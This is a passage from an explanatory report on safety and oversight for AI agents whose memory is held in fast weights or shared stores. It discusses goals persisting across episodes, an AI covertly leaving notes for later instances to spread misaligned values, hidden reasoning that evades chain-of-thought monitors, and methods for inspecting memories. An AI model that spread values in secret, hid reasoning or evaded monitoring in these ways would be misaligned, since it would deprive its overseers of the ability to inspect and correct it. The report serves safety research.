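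None of this carries a goal into an unrelated episode, because the software restores the attention cache along with the fast weights, so the model still has access to the old text. A goal would carry over to a new episode only if the operator loaded the fast weights without the old text, which is technically easy. The configuration guide for RWKV, an open family of recurrent models, describes a setting that names a state file to load at the start, or "None" to start without one.

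In *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir (2026) propose that a personal assistant save the model's state after every session with a user, including the fixed-size state of any recurrent layers, and load it again when the user asks about that session. They also keep the original text as the "memory of record", so the assistant can reread it if a state expires or the company changes the model. The answers this plan produces have not been tested yet, but keeping the text would prevent the worst case, in which a saved state is the only record of what a user told the assistant.

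Sharing fast weights between agents matters at least as much as saving them between episodes. Suppose a company lets one agent work on its code for a week, then starts 500 new agents from that agent's fast weights so they don't have to read the code themselves. All 500 would start with whatever the first agent had picked up that week. The effect on the model would be nearly the same as that of a software update, but no one would have run a training job or, probably, a safety test.

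### One instruction in four places

On Monday a user tells a coding agent to finish moving the company's data to a new database before doing anything else. The agent gets halfway. On Tuesday a colleague starts a new episode and asks it to fix the login page, without mentioning the data move.

If the agent saved a note, the software puts "finish the migration before anything else" into Tuesday's context. If the agent objects or starts on the migration, the colleague can see why. The colleague can usually settle the matter by saying that the login page comes first, and anyone can delete the line once the migration is done. The note never meets the third condition because the software restates the instruction every time, which is also why the instruction is so easy to cancel. A note can also get lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* describes a conversation of 88 turns in which users mentioned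 20 project decisions once each, such as a client's veto on a particular database. When software summarised the conversation and then summarised the summaries, some decisions dropped out, and the model carried on confidently with the usual defaults.

Now suppose that fast weights were the agent's only memory and the software cleared them on Monday evening. The agent would fix the login page and leave the migration half done. That would be safe in one sense, but the instruction was legitimate and the user would be annoyed.

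If the operator instead loads Monday's fast weights into an empty context, the outcome depends first on the gates. Suppose the agent begins Tuesday by reading 5,000 tokens of code. With a Titans-style forgetting gate at 0.001 for every token, 0.7 per cent of Monday's writes would remain after that reading, ignoring momentum. At 0.0001, 61 per cent would remain. These would mix table names, the style of the migration scripts and possibly an inclination to return to them. The colleague might notice nothing, or the agent might keep opening database files when it is supposed to be fixing a login page, with nothing in its context to explain why. Because the inclination would not be stored as text, the colleague could not delete it separately and would have to discard the whole snapshot, including everything useful in it.

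Last, a developer might use Monday's logs to update a memory table that all users share. This change lasts until somebody alters the same entries. But sparse memory finetuning would mostly change entries specific to this migration. The model might then give the right answer when asked what comes first in the project, but if it were asked to fix a login page, it would read other entries and fix the page. It would have learned a fact about the goal without acquiring the goal. If the developer trained on examples of the agent turning down other work, the agent could well do so unprompted, but it might also do so in other companies' projects, months after the migration was finished.

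### How values might change

The migration begins with someone's instruction, but several writers worry more about values that no one asked for. In his 2025 post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd argues that developers will give agents memory because agents that learn on the job are more useful, and that what they learn can change their behavior in ways that matter for alignment. A new belief can change how an agent acts on an old value, even if the value stays the same. This applies equally to memory stored in a text file and memory stored in weights.

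Alex Mallen added a mechanism later in 2025, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. Values that involve long-term influence should spread through a shared memory better than others. Unlike most values, they give a model a particular reason to pass them on, because future instances that share them will help to achieve them. Mallen's example is an AI that in some contexts dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves a prominent note about this in a memory bank that humans can't read. Later instances find the note and care slightly more about the issue, so a rare, short-lived reaction could grow into a lasting aim. Tests before release might miss it, since it would emerge from a long chain of events during deployment that testers can't easily reproduce.

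Mallen considers text, stored vectors and regular retraining as possible channels, but doubts that every kind of retraining would work. If human ratings determine what the training reinforces, for instance, a model has no built-in way of leaving a message. Fast weights are an awkward channel for a similar reason, since they have no command for saving something. A model with the goal of influencing its successors could only write text, and could not directly choose which part of it the gradients kept. This makes it harder to spread a goal deliberately than with notes, but does little to prevent accidental spread. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Remedies include separate memories for separate instances and regular resets, both of which are easy to implement with fast weights.

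The 2026 series by Subramani and Arike includes this kind of spread as one of three ways an agent's goals can change. The second is learning on the job from data that nobody selected with safety in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who are paid by billable hours and become less honest about how they spend their time. The third is reflection, in which an agent may resolve a conflict between its goals by adopting a simpler and broader principle, which memory lets it keep. These routes can also combine if an agent picks up a narrow goal at work, generalises it by reflection and passes it on.

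The post uses three distinctions to rate all of these risks. Updates may be *bounded* or *unbounded*, depending on whether the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. They may be *legible* or *inscrutable*, and the memories may belong to one instance or to many. Fast weights that reset after each conversation are inscrutable, but they belong to one instance, and the reset limits how far they can go. If every new agent loads a snapshot of them, the memory is shared and the reset no longer limits it, even though the equations stay the same. The series therefore counts learning within a very long context as continual learning, but as a weaker form than weight updates that persist indefinitely.

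One drawback of legible memories is that an agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few text files can copy them and start new agents with the same personality and aims. An agent that had learned through its weights would first have to steal the weights. A saved fast-weight state is in between. It can be copied as a file, often of a few hundred megabytes, but it works only with the model that produced it, while text works with nearly any model. The post still considers opaque shared memories more dangerous.

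Nobody has settled whether agents would revise their main goals at all. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats two objections as plausible: agents may reflect only on their strategies, and their training may give them motives good enough that reflection changes little. It lists experiments on the question as future work. One would train a model to have two conflicting goals, each active in a different context, and then put it in a situation where both apply.

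Much may depend on how firmly training fixes a model's character. The series expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make the assistant's values hard to override, even under substantial finetuning, and suggests that companies could add a little more of this training every day to models that learn in use. But a saved snapshot of the fast weights may not work properly once the slow weights change, so a company that retrained its model daily would probably have to discard its snapshots each time and rebuild them from the original text.

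## How a memory held in weights can be inspected

Suppose the coding agent that spent Monday on a data migration keeps opening database files on Tuesday, when it should be fixing a login page. If the agent keeps notes, an engineer can search them for "database", check the notes file's history to see when the agent wrote each line, and delete the line that causes the trouble. Software can do much of this automatically. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that when an agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what the agent kept as well as what it saw.

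If the agent's memory is in fast weights, the engineer has a snapshot of those weights, perhaps 300 MB of numbers that mean nothing individually. But the snapshot is complete, and the engineer can load, alter and run it as often as necessary. The engineer can investigate it in several ways, each suited to different questions.

### Replaying the log

Fast weights depend only on the starting weights and the text the model has processed, so anyone with the original model and a complete log can run the text through again and rebuild the memory as it was at any moment. The log has to include the model's output, its tool results, and where each chunk began.

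Replay is most informative when the engineer changes the log. If the agent stops opening database files after a replay that omits one document, that document probably caused the habit. Replaying without the document is also the cleanest way to remove a write, because subtracting the write from the weights would leave later corrections in place. An agent that processes 50,000 tokens a day processes 1.5 million in a month, or 1,500 chunks of 1,000 tokens. If one chunk is responsible, the engineer can find it in about 11 replays by halving the number of candidate chunks each time.

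This search fails if several passages produced the same habit, because removing any one of them changes little. The agent's own writing causes a similar problem. If a document on Monday made the agent favour database work, everything it wrote afterwards may reflect that preference, and those texts stay in the log when the document is removed.

A rebuilt memory may also differ slightly from the original, and the differences could grow over a long replay. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, and graphics chips don't always use the same order. Saving a snapshot every night would limit both the drift and the computation, since no replay would cover more than a day. For a table that several users' conversations write to, the engineer would need everyone's text in the right order, which privacy rules may forbid. Even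 with a perfect replay, the engineer could find only the source of a change, not what the model learned from it.

### Subtracting the starting weights

The simplest way to isolate what a memory has gained is to subtract its starting weights. For a linear memory that writes by plain addition, the difference D = Wₜ − W₀ is the sum of the products vkᵀ that the layer has written. As in linear attention, multiplying D by a chosen key k returns a mixture of the stored values:

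Dk = v₁(k₁ · k) + v₂(k₂ · k) + … + vₜ(kₜ · k)

An engineer can therefore query the memory directly. To find out what it holds about Okafor's office, they run "Okafor's office is room" through the model and multiply D by the query vector that the layer produces. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) describes how Gated DeltaNet performs nearly the same operation before every write. With the delta rule, each v in the sum is the correction that the layer wrote, not the token's full value. If the memory also fades, the starting weights fade with it, so the engineer has to subtract the faded starting weights, or the fading will look like new content.

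Recovering a list of everything in the memory is much harder. Suppose D has the rows (3, 2) and (5, 7). The layer could have stored (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) and (2, 7) under (0, 1). It could also have stored (3.4, 8.6) under (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.2, 0.2) under (−0.8, 0.6), which gives the same matrix. With a log, the engineer would know which keys the layer used, but that isn't always enough to recover the values. If the layer wrote three values under three overlapping keys, the engineer can't work out the six numbers in those values from the four in D. A layer whose keys have 128 numbers reaches this limit after 128 tokens.

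A matrix can still be informative when nobody can separate the writes stored in it. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) studied adapters, the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. The same adapter can be split into factors in infinitely many ways, so they convert each adapter to a standard form that lists its independent directions. A second model takes this form as input and predicts what the adapter does and how well it performs, without running the original model. One direction may combine hundreds of writes, so the method is closer to classifying a memory than to reading its contents.

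The directions also show which inputs a change can affect. The change has no effect on an input at right angles to all of them, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains for image generators. After 20 writes to a layer whose keys have 128 numbers, at least 108 independent directions remain unaffected, but after a long document there may be none.

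The one direct attempt here to translate the directions into words went badly. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined adapters for agents that play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The strongest directions pointed to the game's command words. But in every adapter tested, most of those words ranked first for at least one layer and direction, so the rankings didn't show how any particular adapter differed from the others.

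### Probing the state

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about a larger model's situation from the larger model's internal numbers. For example, a developer could collect thousands of snapshots of these numbers, label each by whether the agent had been told to finish a migration first, and train a probe to predict the label. Training requires examples with known answers, and the probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information.

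The best direct evidence on recurrent memories comes from *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026). It compares how well the intermediate results of a task can be read from two parts of Mamba models: the recurrent state, which carries information from token to token, and the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. It uses readouts that need less setup than a trained probe. Reading the state worked better on five of six task families in Mamba-1, all six in Mamba-2, and five and four in two versions of Mamba-3. These counts use the best of several state readouts for each family, which favours the state somewhat. A plain sum of the state and residual readings is a fairer comparison, and it beat the residual stream alone on five or six families in every model.

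Inspecting only the activations passed between layers may therefore miss information held in the memory. None of these models uses the delta rule, so it's unclear how well the same tools would work on the memories in Qwen or Kimi.

Other tools trace a memory's output back to the tokens that influenced it. *LaTIM* (2025) does this for Mamba by expanding the chain of updates into separate contributions from each earlier token. This kind of tracing can produce too much data to inspect easily. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) compares a small Mamba vision model with 384 channels to a Transformer with 3 attention heads. If each channel's state has 16 numbers, one Mamba layer produces 6,144 maps of which token influenced which, while the Transformer layer produces 3. Researchers can average the maps, but this may hide a rare influence.

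### Asking a model what has changed

Much more work exists on ordinary finetuning, where researchers compare a model's weights before and after training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe such changes in words. They made 4,760 small weight changes, each of which gave a model a hidden favourite topic. For example, one changed model talked about basketball only if the user's message began with a particular code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these changes, intended to make a changed model correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

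On the 100 remaining changes, answers from Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 on average for similarity to the true topic. Asking the changed model directly, without the adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code. A second adapter learned to summarise news stories that a model had trained on, but neither adapter could do the other's job:

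| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The method also failed to identify what triggered the behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code, but the adapters got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. With the coding agent, this kind of tool might reveal a preference for database work but not when that preference takes effect.

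Later work suggests that models already have some ability to report such changes. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), adding one fixed vector at a single layer of Qwen3-14B made the model report its trained behaviours 2.38 times as often. However, an adapter can interfere with the change it is supposed to describe. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a design that receives the original layer's output and the effect of the finetuning as separate inputs.

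In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of finetuning without using examples of labelled changes. They ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations over the first few tokens. This difference reflected the subject of the finetuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model finetuned on risky financial advice, it translated into words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding an amplified version of the difference to the finetuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its finetuning data.

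They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. It identified at least the broad aim for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. The agent with the results was less successful at identifying details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30 per cent of the models.

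### How far these results apply to fast weights

No published work appears to test either method on fast weights. In some ways, fast weights should be easier to read than finetuned weights, because the inspector has the exact starting point and can produce labelled examples easily. Goel and colleagues had to run thousands of separate training jobs to produce theirs, whereas a model with fast weights would only have to process thousands of documents with known contents.

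A broad goal might also be easier to find than a single fact. Minder and colleagues attribute their result to a theme shared by all the finetuning examples, which pushed the model in the same direction whatever text it read. A goal that influences many situations could do the same. In the earlier example of a memory that returns 0.3g for every query, averaging over unrelated texts would preserve the 0.3g, while the room numbers and table names would partly cancel out.

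The main reason for doubt is that the traces depended on narrow training. They shrank considerably when Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training texts. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad aim of the training. Training on fewer examples also weakened the traces, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A memory just updated on one contract resembles the narrow case, but one updated over a month of varied office work is much more like the mixed case. Most inner loops also take only small steps on each passage, which may weaken the traces further.

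A model with fast weights updates its memory as it reads, so asking it about its memory changes that memory. An inspector would have to turn off updates during questioning or reload the memory snapshot before each question.

### Clearing the memory

An engineer can test whether a snapshot changes an agent's behavior by running the same task with the snapshot and with the starting weights. If the agent opens database files only with the snapshot, the memory is the cause, provided the rest of the context stays the same. Both versions need many runs because models choose their words partly at random. The test requires no understanding of how the memory works or what its numbers mean, which is useful because the inner objective is a poor guide to the memory's contents. A third version with a memory from an unrelated project would help distinguish the effect of Monday's work from the effect of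 having any memory at all.

*Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) made this kind of comparison for small Mamba blocks, measuring how much a block's output changed when it processed each token with an empty state. The difference was 13 per cent of the output's size at the first token and more than 60 per cent through most of the prompt, so the blocks were using their state. But a large change inside a model doesn't necessarily mean better answers. In the smaller model by Cai and colleagues, blocking every write to memory barely affected prediction.

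Clearing one part of the memory at a time can show where a behaviour is stored. In *From LoRA to Language*, an agent with a complete adapter won 90 per cent of its games and followed a particular rule in 90 per cent. With only the changes to the feed-forward layers, both figures were 92 per cent. With only the changes to attention, the agent still won 77 per cent of its games but followed the rule in 7 per cent. Measuring wins alone would have missed most of this loss. The result also suggests that feed-forward layers, which TTT-E2E and In-Place Test-Time Training update, can store this kind of behaviour.

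The size of a weight change is a poor substitute for testing what happens when the change is removed. *Frames2LoRA* (2026) turns a video into weight changes for a language model. Some early layers received large changes, but removing those changes hardly affected the score. Removing the changes from several later layers lowered it more.

### Testing snapshots again

A comparison on one task won't show what a memory does in situations nobody thought to try. Safety tests cover more situations, but developers usually run them once, before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them turn out to have good reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, though nobody attacked it or intended the change, and the original report on its refusals is no longer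 accurate.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, add that the same problem affects monitoring after release. Developers tune monitors to the version they tested. As the model changes, a monitor may raise alarms about requests the model has learned to handle, or miss a new kind of failure. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, writes that many alignment techniques also assume a single unchanging model.

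With snapshots, a developer can at least repeat the tests on the memory actually in use. The Oxford group raises the concern that models that learn all the time may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Testing copies avoids this problem, because the developer can discard each copy after its test.

The main obstacle is the number of test runs needed. If a memory makes an agent misbehave in one task out of 100, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. For a million users with separate memories, that is 300 million runs, and the memories will have changed by the next day. Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing after every update ideal but infeasible. They propose instead to study the paths a system can take, by running it through long simulated deployments before release and training monitors to forecast where it is heading. Simulations may still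 miss the long chains of events that Mallen worries about.

Evaluators could save work by retesting only the memories that have changed a lot. The Oxford group suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it passes that limit. The *Frames2LoRA* result suggests that the size of the weight change may be a poor measure of drift, because a small change in the right layer could matter more than a large one elsewhere. A better measure might track the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests. Checking 50 known features after each update would take far less work than trying thousands of prompts, but the Oxford group says tools for tracking features as a model learns don't exist yet.

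### A list of changed entries

Unlike other weight memories, a memory table lets a developer keep a short record of what an update changed. Sparse memory finetuning changes perhaps 500 entries out of a million in one update, so the developer can list those entries with their old values and use the list to undo the latest update. Undoing an older update is harder if later ones changed the same entries.

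A developer can also reduce testing by running the safety tests once and recording which table entries the model reads for each prompt. When the table is in a single layer and everything else is frozen, an update can affect only the prompts for which the model reads a changed entry. If an update changes entries read for 40 of 10,000 test prompts, the developer needs to repeat only those 40. This assumes that the model is processing the same text as in the recorded run, because it may read other entries once its answer differs.

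The list shows where a change happened but not what it means, since each entry is a vector. With several tables, a change in an early layer can also alter which entries a later layer reads. The list would soon be useless for the table that Zhao and Jones's model writes to during use, because the model changes every entry it reads and reads most of the table over a long text.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

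Many models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which monitors can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing anything. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that doesn't pass through a readable step, where each operation uses the result of the one before.

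In an ordinary Transformer, information moves up through the layers until the model produces a token. A late layer can send its result back to an early one only through that token, which people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the longest chain of operations Gemma 3 27B can run without passing through a readable token is at most 11,662 operations. Writing a longer answer barely raises this limit.

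A model that can write to memory without using text can work something out, store the result as numbers and continue from there later, without putting the result into tokens. If the memory persists across episodes, the model's size and the length of its text alone no longer limit the depth of its computation. At Gemma's figure of nearly 12,000 operations per round, 1,000 rounds of reading, computing and writing could form a chain of nearly 12 million operations.

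Fast weights vary in how much opaque serial depth they add. When every layer has its own memory, information can move up to later layers or forward to later tokens, but never back down to earlier layers. Some of the resulting chains of computation are also shorter than they look. For example, a memory that sums 100,000 writes can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 17 rounds. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that delta-rule layers allow a similar but somewhat less efficient shortcut. They therefore consider the increase in serial depth in models such as Kimi K3 moderate but still somewhat concerning.

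In the shared memory designed by Cai and colleagues, early layers can read what late layers wrote during the previous chunk. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, information can pass from late layers back to early ones about 24 times in a text of 100,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues also report that their trained models depend on these routes between layers.

Among the designs that train at inference, Sheffield and colleagues worry most about those like TTT-E2E, whose outer loop trains the model through its own weight updates. That training rewards the model for storing whatever will help it later, even if the stored material isn't readable. They worry less about simple dynamic evaluation because it has no such outer loop. They consider even TTT-E2E much less dangerous than a model that feeds its hidden state back to itself at every token, unless the weight updates are very frequent.

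The measure counts gradient steps that a model takes during an episode, but excludes the same steps if a company takes them between episodes, because it classes those as training rather than part of the model's reasoning. All these figures describe how much hidden reasoning a design allows, and they aren't evidence that any current model uses that capacity.

### What a readable note can leave out

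Text can also leave out what an inspector needs to know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable step shows only part of a computation at one moment, not the whole procedure. For example, an agent might write "use supplier B" without noting that its only reason was a discount that has since ended. A reader would know what the agent is going to do but not that the reason no longer applies.

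Notes can also mean more to a model than to a person. In theory, a Transformer can hide undetectable messages in ordinary-looking text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite some evidence that this is hard in practice, from experiments in which models that needed to write out their reasoning struggled to hide it from a monitor. But training can make written reasoning harder to follow without changing the architecture, an effect that Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude from their measure. They note that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, for reasons that remain unclear.

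A growing file of notes makes old safety tests less informative, just as changing weights do. Pacchiardi and colleagues include stored text among the ways a system can change after release. Unlike weights, individual notes are easy for an inspector to experiment on. Deleting a line and repeating the task shows whether the agent depends on that line. If it does, the inspector can have another model reword the line and try again. A change in behaviour would then suggest that the exact wording carried something that its plain meaning did not.
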